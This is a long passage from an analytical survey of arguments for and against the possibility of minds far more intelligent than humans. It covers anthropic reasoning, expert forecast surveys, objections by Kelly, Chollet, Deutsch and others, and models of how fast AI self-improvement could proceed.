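The argument also requires that far more intelligent minds are possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit" and points to the constraints on the brain. Its roughly 10¹¹ neurons have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. They fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second.

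Carlsmith takes the comparison between brains and machines from Bostrom's 2014 book. A modern chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times the top rate of a neuron. Signals sent as light travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. A supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse, and its performance doesn't decline after a few hours of work.

These restrictions are good evidence that a mind better than ours is possible, because a machine could do the same thinking with more speed and memory. They also support the possibility of a vastly faster mind, but they are weaker evidence for vastly better thinking. Vinge's sped-up dog, which Walsh also cites, would think faster but no better. Size alone isn't enough either, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours.

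Carlsmith's other evidence is the variation in ability among humans and across species. All healthy human brains have roughly the same size, speed and energy supply, yet some people solve problems that others cannot. Fairly small differences in how a brain works can therefore matter a lot, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the cleverest person so far had the best possible arrangement. This suggests that a mind somewhat better than the best human's could exist, but the variation among humans does not show how far the improvements could go.

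The variation across species is much larger. It shows that a gap as large as the one between mice and humans can exist, but not that there is room for another such gap above us. Carlsmith also mentions that machines already match or exceed people at particular tasks, such as arithmetic and board games. The human level is therefore no barrier on those tasks, but a machine could be far ahead on each of them and still lack general intelligence.

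Even McDermott, who saw little reason to think AI++ possible, agreed that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible. If humans are close to that lowest level, there is probably some room above us. Walsh also sees no reason to think we are at the limit, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he sees equally little reason to think the limit must be far above us.

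Walsh's example of a possible limit is Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger social groups, and researchers infer from this that a human can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. No law of physics sets this number, and intelligence might have similar limits that emerge from its complexity. But Dunbar's number rises with brain size, so it is a poor example of a limit that would also apply to larger minds.

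The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful class, one able to compute what no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that AI++ needn't belong to a more powerful class. If human minds are computable, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class, even though they differ enormously in intelligence.

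Walsh also objects that human intelligence is not a special point at which rapid growth must begin. Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to be. He notes that an intelligence explosion could in principle start with a machine less intelligent than a human, if the machine were good enough at improving itself. But Walsh is right that people might build a machine more intelligent than themselves that is still not intelligent enough to start one.

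### Being human as evidence

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that our being human is evidence against superintelligent minds existing in the future. Anthropic arguments draw conclusions from the fact that we exist as the observers we are. For example, if 95% of people have one variant of a gene, someone who hasn't been tested should be 95% confident of having it. Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* extends this idea by holding that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their "reference class", the group to which they should compare themselves.

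Pereira wants to include every conscious being, past, present and future. But animals greatly outnumber people, so a random conscious being would almost certainly not be human. He therefore proposes the *Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, which samples moments of experience instead of individuals and gives more weight to the moments of larger minds. On this rule a human moment counts for more than a mouse's, which might make human experience fairly typical after all. The argument then has three premises:

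1. If anyone creates one AI++, many will follow.
2. If there are many, most of the experience that ever exists, weighted by size of mind, will be theirs.
3. By the sampling assumption, it probably won't be, because then we would expect to be AI++ ourselves.

So we probably won't create AI++. To see how strong this argument could be, suppose someone initially gives AI++ a 50% chance. Suppose also that AI++ would have 99.9% of all experience if it came, and that humans would have nearly all of it otherwise. Finding oneself human is then about a thousand times more likely without AI++, so the probability of AI++ falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

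The sampling assumption is the easiest part of the argument to reject. Pereira adds the weighting because humans would otherwise be untypical, but one could accept that we are untypical. There is no agreed way to measure the size of a mind, although Pereira suggests that a measure from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, might serve. One could also choose a narrower reference class, such as beings who don't yet know whether AI++ will exist. No AI++ would belong to that class, so the fact that we aren't AI++ would not be evidence about whether it will exist.

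Under a rival rule, the *self-indication assumption*, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom discussed it in their commentary on Chalmers, who was fairly sympathetic to it. If one also weights observers by the size of their minds, the future with AI++ in the example gets a thousand times as much initial weight, because it contains a thousand times as much experience. This exactly cancels Pereira's effect and returns the probability to 50%.

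Pereira defends reasoning about people who don't yet exist with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people will each receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others will each receive one in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the century should bet on the later one, because if everyone did, five thousand would win and three would lose. But the later five thousand in this example are certain to exist, while Pereira's argument is about whether the future minds will exist at all.

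His other premises are open to doubt. There might be only a few AI++ systems, or most computing power might go to simulations of minds like ours. Pereira thinks simulations are unlikely to change the balance, because a computer can't simulate a world as complex as its own in real time. Machines might also lack consciousness, in which case they wouldn't be part of the sample. Pereira replies that a machine built more like a brain could be conscious. But superintelligence is a matter of performance, so even if the rest of the argument succeeded, it wouldn't count against unconscious superintelligence.

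Prinz (2013) argued against Chalmers that if AI++ is inevitable and can create many simulated people, we are probably simulated ourselves. He thought our creators would probably destroy us before we could build an AI++ that threatened them. Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations at once to gather statistics, without watching them, and would have little reason to feel threatened. He added that a creator switching us off would count as a defeater, which his argument already allows for.

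### What researchers expect

Most surveys of researchers' expectations cover only machines at or somewhat above the human level. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI authors. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

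They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median estimates were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked about a more demanding level of machine intelligence. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is closer to AI+ than to AI, though the machines don't have to be *much* better. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the results, put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047, thirteen years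 earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. The forecast date for HLMI became earlier again, moving to 2042. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less.

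According to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions, then later checks how accurate those predictions were. In late spring 2026 it asked about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Answers to that question don't show how intelligent respondents expect machines to become.

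| Survey | What machines can do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| The same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
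| The same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |

In the 2024 survey, the date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do the whole job. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording may explain part of it. The gap suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast. Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, found that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s.

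Far fewer surveys ask about machines far more intelligent than humans. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year figure was 90% among those who had attended the conferences on general AI, who made up more than two fifths of the sample, but only 50% among the most cited authors. Most respondents therefore didn't expect a sudden jump, but many thought it likely that Chalmers's step from AI to something well above it would happen within his "decades". Müller and Bostrom didn't define "greatly", and a machine could greatly surpass every human professional without being as far above us as we are above mice.

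The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about human-level AI and superintelligence in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only 5.9%, or about six people, thought superintelligence already existed, defined as a system considerably better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Another 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. The sample is too small to establish what the field believes, but the respondents mostly regarded superintelligence as a separate, later step, even though many of them thought human-level AI had arrived.

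## Objections to the idea of a far greater mind, since 2011

Chalmers's argument and the surveys assume that minds far more intelligent than ours are possible. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence has a scale on which a machine could be far above us. The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans can understand anything that can be understood, which would mean that no other kind of mind could understand more. Other critics accept that machines may vastly outperform us but attribute this to better equipment.

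### Intelligence without a ladder

In his *Wired* article *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet squirrels are poor at most of what people do well. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and Kelly thinks this is because no such ranking exists. Each animal has its own mixture of abilities, and so will each machine. He expects machines to be "extra-human" instead of superhuman.

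Different abilities may well lack a common scale, but some minds can be compared without one. Suppose a person scores 5, 5 and 5 at mathematics, planning and persuasion, and a machine scores 9, 8 and 9. The machine comes out ahead under any weighting because it does better at every task. A second machine that scores 9, 9 and 2 comes out ahead if the three tasks count equally, but if persuasion counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, it gets 4.8 and the person gets 5. Kelly is wrong about the first machine but right about the second, because whether the second is "smarter" than the person depends on how much one values each task.

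Kelly doubts that anyone will build a machine that beats humans at every task, because he thinks every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. But a machine could be worse than some specialist at each task and still be better than humans at all of them. A smartphone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, yet it is a better camera, map and calculator than most households had in 1980. Trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, and a machine can use far more power and memory than a brain.

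He also argues from the history of industry. After two hundred years, machines as a class can beat us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is good evidence about physical machines but poor evidence about software, because a crane that could also cut hair would be clumsy and expensive, whereas one program can easily pass a chess position to another.

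Dominance leaves a serious problem unsolved, which is how to decide what tasks count. If the list includes remembering where acorns are buried, humans don't dominate squirrels. Leike and Hutter proved that if it includes every computable task, no agent dominates any other. Bostrom's definition avoids both results by requiring only superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", but then the answer depends on how one divides up the domains. Suppose a machine beats us in 98 domains out of 100 and fails at nursing and at raising children. If those two were split into fifty separate skills, the same machine would beat us in 98 domains out of 148, or about two thirds.

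### Minds fitted to their surroundings

Chollet made a related objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system and can't be raised without limit like a "brain in jar". In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He suggested that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms and might not survive a few days. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which give every possible problem equal weight.

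Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by comparing ways of predicting a coin. The crudest rule always expects heads with a probability of 73%. A more general rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, learns from the flips so far: after M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, for instance, it gives tails a chance of one in six. A person can do this too, and can also notice that a sequence repeats. If each of them always bets on the side that seems more likely, their long-run success rates are as follows:

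| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 73% | 7% | 33% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% |
| Person who also looks for patterns | 73% | 93% | Nearly 100% |

In the long run, each predictor dominates the one above it on these three tasks. But the flexibility of the more general ones has drawbacks. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to settle on 73%, which the fixed rule uses from the start, and in a universe where patterns usually broke off, a person who trusted them would do badly. Yudkowsky argues that we don't live in such a universe. People have walked on the Moon, though evolution didn't prepare us for it, because learning from experience works there too.

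He grants that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised to run an octopus's eight arms. But people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes, or train a program to do it.

So some minds are more general than others in a world like ours, even if Chollet is right that every mind suits some environments better than others. However, the only method Yudkowsky ranks above humans in his ordering is the one AIXI uses to predict, and no computer can run it. The ordering doesn't show how many buildable minds lie between humans and that method.

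### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of Kelly's view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Their definition of intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, but they think any way of weighting the many kinds of goal and environment would be arbitrary. One formula might give a system an overall score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score.

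Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks like us, and expect AI to be "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman at some things and worse than humans at others, and even where it excels, it sometimes makes mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image-recognition programs, which may completely mislabel a picture after changes that no person can see. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs don't understand the images. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that are invisible to us. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little from a machine's high IQ score about what else it can do.

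The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far ahead of us in some areas and well behind in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such AI is much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task, because as long as machines have a different architecture from ours, we will probably keep some strengths that they lack.

This objection is about what is likely, and it accepts that superintelligence is a coherent idea. The inference from architecture is weaker than it looks, because a different design explains why a machine makes *different* mistakes without showing that it must make more of them. If doctors miss five tumours in a hundred and a machine misses only one, patients are better off with the machine, even if no doctor would have missed that one. Strange errors would be a real obstacle to superintelligence if they came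 from a weakness in an ability that many others depend on, such as keeping track of a long plan.

The argument also applies less to some routes than to others. An emulated human brain on fast hardware, for example, would have the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

### Humans as universal explainers

Kelly thinks minds differ too much to be ranked. Deutsch thinks all minds capable of explaining the world have the same explanatory range. He defended this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and an online thread, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, reproduces the main passages. In them, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

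Deutsch replies that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If nothing could make up for what humans lack, then only superhumans could understand part of the world, and he regards that claim as no better than belief in the supernatural. He concludes that humans can explain whatever can be explained. He guesses that every true AI would also be a "general-purpose explainer", and therefore a person.

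Behind this stands an argument from computation, which Deutsch set out for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory and time.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. Whatever another mind does is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
4. So another mind can do nothing that a human brain couldn't do with enough extra speed and memory.
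5. People can add speed and memory, using the same technology that the other mind runs on.

The third step relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. *Darwin's Simuniverses* stresses that, under this principle, machines inside the universe, such as laptops and brains, can simulate any part of it as accurately as one likes. The principle would be empty if the universal computer stood outside the universe. Deutsch uses it against the suggestion that some abilities, such as love or mathematical insight, need special hardware. That hardware would still work by sending signals to the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person born without the ability could acquire it.

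These steps concern what a brain *could* run, not what it does run. Two identical laptops are equally universal even if one has a champion chess program and the other a beginner's. Deutsch himself told Patel that an ape's brain could probably hold a human mind if someone altered it neuron by neuron. He thinks an ape's smaller memory might not matter much, because people don't use all of theirs at once. If he is right, equally universal brains can differ in intelligence as much as apes and people do, so the argument from computation can't rule out another gap of that size above us.

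The argument then depends on Deutsch's further claim that human thinking, as well as the hardware it runs on, is already universal. Nothing can have a wider range than a universal explainer, but two universal minds could still differ in what they can do in practice, as much as tally marks and ordinary numerals do. Both notations can represent every whole number, but writing a million takes a million strokes in tallies and only seven digits in numerals, and nobody could do serious arithmetic with the strokes.

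It is also unclear whether humans are universal. Deutsch argues that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, since otherwise one could call anything impossible. Undecidable questions in mathematics meet this standard, because a proof shows that no procedure can settle them all. Even so, he thinks they wouldn't stop us from understanding physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could name it and study its properties. His argument is a good reason not to give up on a problem too early, but the lack of a known limit doesn't prove that there is none. Direct evidence of a limit would be hard to find because, as a reader in the thread remarks, a human can't think of an example of something humans can't think of.

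### What a person could understand in a lifetime

Deutsch concedes that there are practical limits. We die, so we can have only so many conversations, and some versions of the travelling-salesman problem would take us longer than the age of the universe. The concession is larger than it sounds. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone who did these with pencil and paper, at one operation a second and without sleep, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of another person's brain activity. They could "in principle" run any program that a brain can, but too slowly for it ever to be of use to them.

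An explanation is a fairer test than a simulation, since it can be far shorter than what it explains. But a lifetime still limits how long an explanation a person can read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. Most of the explanations science has found so far are far shorter than that, but we may have found them first because they were short.

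Working memory is a tighter limit. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, so they group them, as when a chess player sees a castled king and its pawns as one thing. A system of fifty parts in which every pair interacts has 1,225 interactions. A person can learn the system piece by piece if the interactions fall into groups. Otherwise, the person can write them all down but still can't consider them together.

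Readers in the thread doubt that the notebook helps with understanding at all. One points out that a person with unlimited paper and time could compute an unimaginably large number without grasping it. Another says that if the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil combined, then the person alone doesn't have it, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't know Chinese. He says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every step of Boolean logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out the steps again if he forgot them.

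Patel questioned Deutsch about the differences between people. In a national survey, between 21 and 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, at which people can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that nothing in the hardware of such a large group stops them from learning quantum computing, though they might have to absorb a whole culture first. Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a physical cause. Deutsch replied that the same correlation could come from some similarity in how adults treat such twins that nobody has thought to measure. His explanation seems strained, but the dispute matters less here than one might expect. If a person never acquires some "software", the effect on what they achieve is the same as if the cause were physical.

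Deutsch's strongest answer is that people could add hardware to themselves. The reader with the kindergarten example accepts that if his brain grew by slow additions that came to feel like parts of himself, his future self might understand anything. He doubts only that this future self could explain it to him now. But a human with that much added speed and memory would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. So even if Deutsch is entirely right, his argument shows that such minds could exist, because we could become them.

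*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short online critique, illustrates the mistake by pointing out that all Turing-complete computers can run the same programs, yet nobody thinks they are all equally capable. Kelly makes the same point against those who expect silicon to reproduce human thought. He argues that kinds of thinking that are equivalent given unlimited time are not equivalent in real time, and that "real time makes a huge difference". It is therefore hard to accept both his objection to superintelligence and Deutsch's.

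### Truths closed to us, and minds above animals

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite of Deutsch's view. He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. He believed humans are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. We know our experiences only through introspection and our neurons only through observation, and he argued that no concept we can build from either source will connect the two.

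McGinn argues that the missing property is natural and that a complete explanation exists, but that humans can't reach it. This answers Deutsch's charge that anything beyond human understanding would have to be supernatural, since electrons are beyond a dog's understanding and are not supernatural. McGinn also says why the limit exists, as Deutsch demands.

The case for closure on this one problem is weak. Many things baffled people for centuries before somebody thought of the right concept, so a long failure doesn't show that success is impossible. Physicists work with quantum theory although nobody can picture what it describes, which suggests that mathematics can take us past the concepts that come naturally. Even if McGinn is right about humans, it doesn't follow that some other mind could do better.

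Superintelligence doesn't require closure, however. There may be theories that people could follow once shown them but would never discover on their own. A mind that regularly found such theories would be far ahead of us in practice, even if we could understand them all afterwards.

Bostrom argues for quality superintelligence from the gap between humans and other animals, which he attributes to a difference in how our brains are built. Animals have no complex language, make few tools, and are poor at long-term planning and abstract thought. Slowness doesn't explain this, and neither does a shortage of computing power, since the brains of elephants and whales probably have more of it than ours. Numbers and organisation don't explain it either, since ants live in large, orderly societies, and people in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still have language and make plans. Chimpanzees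 and dolphins remain far behind us even after intensive training.

Bostrom also cites people who can't recognise faces or follow a tune but are otherwise as intelligent as anyone else. Normal abilities therefore depend on specialised circuits, not just on having enough brainpower. He infers that there may be useful talents for which no creature has the circuits.

The comparison with animals is convincing evidence that quality of intelligence is separate from speed and numbers, at least below the human level. Deutsch would say that no such difference exists above us, because the ability to explain things was the last great step. Talents that humans lack are a better reply to him than the comparison with animals. Nobody can recognise a face by reading a description of each pixel, although the description leaves nothing out. A living cell or an economy could contain patterns that another mind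 would see at a glance and that we could confirm only line by line. Neither side has much evidence about whether many such talents exist.

### Better minds or better equipment

Most of the advantages of digital hardware look like better equipment rather than better thinking, so one could grant all of them and still deny that they add up to a greater mind. A crane can lift far more than a person, but it does nothing else. On this view, a machine that outperformed every research institute would be an ordinary thinker with exceptionally good tools.

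In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) says that winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* gave a misleading impression of the intelligence of IBM's Watson program. He says Watson won largely because it could press its button without waiting for a nerve signal to travel from brain to arm. It searched a large store of text by fairly shallow methods and understood none of it. Wilks thinks any superintelligence worth the name would have to understand what it reads, whereas Bostrom had suggested that a much larger system of this kind, holding the whole Library of Congress, would be at least weakly superintelligent.

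Institutions can also achieve a great deal without any change in human minds. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to somebody in 1517. They wouldn't recognise it as a way of cooling a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Human brains have hardly changed in five centuries, so the difference comes from accumulated knowledge and the societies that keep it. Chollet goes further and claims that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence at all.

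But culture can't be the whole explanation, or trained chimpanzees would benefit from it as we do. Yudkowsky compares the wild children to the part of the brain that handles vision, which doesn't develop properly without light, even though the ability to see isn't stored in the light. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution didn't favor brains that could manage without them.

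The line between a mind and its equipment is also hard to draw. We count the memory inside a person's skull as part of the mind and a notebook as equipment, but a computer's memory could be either. Humans have roughly a thousand times as many neurons as mice, so if extra memory and faster parts never count towards a better mind, part of our advantage over mice is only equipment too.

A bolder form of the objection is that thinking consists of a fixed set of basic operations and that humans already have them all, so more power could only make the same operations faster. Even if this were true, it would not limit what one can build from those operations. Engineers can make any digital circuit from a single kind of logic gate, so a pocket calculator and a supercomputer could both be built from that gate. They would differ in the number of gates and how they are arranged.

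The distinction hardly matters to whether superintelligence could exist, because superintelligence is defined by performance. The person from 1517 would feel the same cold air without understanding the design, whether the designer was a genius or drew on five centuries of physics.

The distinction does affect whether people could narrow the gap. People can share some of a machine's equipment, such as a search engine, so if its lead came mainly from its library, giving people the same library would help. This wouldn't work for a lead that came from speed, because we can't yet make people's neurons faster.

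Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In his example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly underrates what thought can do with existing data. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses by studying observations Tycho Brahe had already made, though no amount of cleverness would have replaced those observations.

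Wilks finds it odd to suppose, as Bostrom does, that one form of superintelligence would lead to the others, because faster processors had not by themselves made AI any better; the improvements came from new theories and algorithms, and from greater capacity. But Bostrom claims that a fast mind could develop the technology for a better one. If that takes new theories, a mind that does a century of research in an hour has a good chance of finding them, unless they depend on slow experiments.

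Better institutions might offer a similar route to superintelligence. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates that the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of important advances stayed about the same. He says this is because science is organised in a way that can't absorb most of what scientists discover. Others reply that the easy discoveries came first. If he is even partly right, much better organisation could produce a collective superintelligence from people no cleverer than today's.

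Speed superintelligence withstands all these objections best, and quality superintelligence is the most vulnerable to them. A sped-up human mind would outdo an ordinary one even if there were no common scale of intelligence and no new kind of thought. Wilks observes that its hands would move no faster, and that a superfast teacher or diplomat might not be very successful. But such a mind could slow down to talk to us.

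| If this were true | Would it rule out speed superintelligence? | Collective? | Quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities have no common scale, and no single entity can beat us at all of them (Kelly) | No, if doing the same things sooner counts as better | No, if a group of specialists counts as one system | Yes: other minds would be different, not better |
| Every mind is fitted to a particular environment (Chollet) | No, in surroundings that suit humans | No, in surroundings that suit its members | Only an all-purpose version; a mind better suited to our world could still exist |
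| AI will be strong and weak in places unlike ours (Chilson and Schwitzgebel) | No; a sped-up human would keep our pattern of abilities | No, but it becomes less likely if the members share a weakness | No, but it becomes less likely |
| Humans can explain anything explicable (Deutsch) | No | No | Yes, if it means grasping what we never could; no, if it means finding what we never would |
| The "super" lies only in equipment and institutions | No, though the name would mislead | No, though the name would mislead | Yes, as a better kind of thinking; equal performance remains possible |

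## How far and how fast self-improvement could go, since 2013

Even if minds far more intelligent than ours can exist, machines that improve themselves might take centuries to reach that level, or stop long before it. Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, better designers produce proportionately better designs, but the thesis doesn't specify how long this takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, which increase the amount of thinking it can reinvest. He argued that the key issue is the size of these "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

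### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky starts with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which then releases more neutrons. The chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction can't sustain itself, and if k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

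Self-improvement would slow to a stop if k, the further improvement gained per unit of improvement reinvested, were below 1. Many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself might gain only log w. A thousand units would return 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting those 6.9 units would add less than 0.01 to the return.

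If k were just above 1, the result would be what Yudkowsky calls combustion. The world economy, in which many clever people reinvest what they earn and discover, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In this scenario, machines would gradually take over more of this work and raise the growth rate. Hanson, for example, predicted an economy with a doubling time between a month and a year.

An intelligence explosion needs a k well above 1. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain may not get much harder with each step. Yudkowsky calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches roughly the same conclusion after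 a longer analysis. The evidence is still weak because it comes from a single evolutionary line and doesn't provide a value of k for a machine.

The reactor's speed depended on how soon its neutrons came out, as well as on k. About 0.6% of them came out late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software could improve much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if both got the same return from each round of improvement.

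### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff had tried to put dates on such a process in the 1980s. Ord retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs take over the research that doubles it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to 4, they would complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

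The original calculation in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is slower and includes a budget. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and that it would halve every two years once machines had doubled the research community. Cheaper computing then buys more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still. This gives

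dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where c is the size of the research community compared with the original human one, a is 0.1733 and R is the yearly spending. A value of R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price.

For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. With R = 1 this takes a little under five years, with R = 0.1 about eleven, and with R = 0.01 a little over twenty-one. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite, since an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in eleven years.

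In the model, twice as many researchers make costs fall twice as fast, however advanced the technology is. Much of the later debate is about this assumption.

### One equation for many kinds of growth

Economists often describe such feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is a machine's capability, k sets the overall pace (it is not the k of the reactor) and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

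| r | Kind of growth | Time for A to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 999 years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 61 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 2 years | 1.94 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 1 year | 0.999 years |

Below 1, growth continues but its yearly percentage rate falls. At 1, the rate is constant. Above 1, the rate keeps rising and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called *singular growth*.

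Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth helps to show where r might come from. Ord explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. In their version, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A doubles the number of artificial researchers a given set of chips can run. Doubling the researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate β. Then r = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15% when β is 0.4 and lowers it by 13% when β is 0.8.

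So progress can accelerate even though each idea is harder to find than the last, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. Ord adds that this is a model of a *labour* explosion, with more and more researchers of the same ability, and that it doesn't cover what would happen if they also became cleverer.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines a similar model from Bostrom's 2014 book:

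Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

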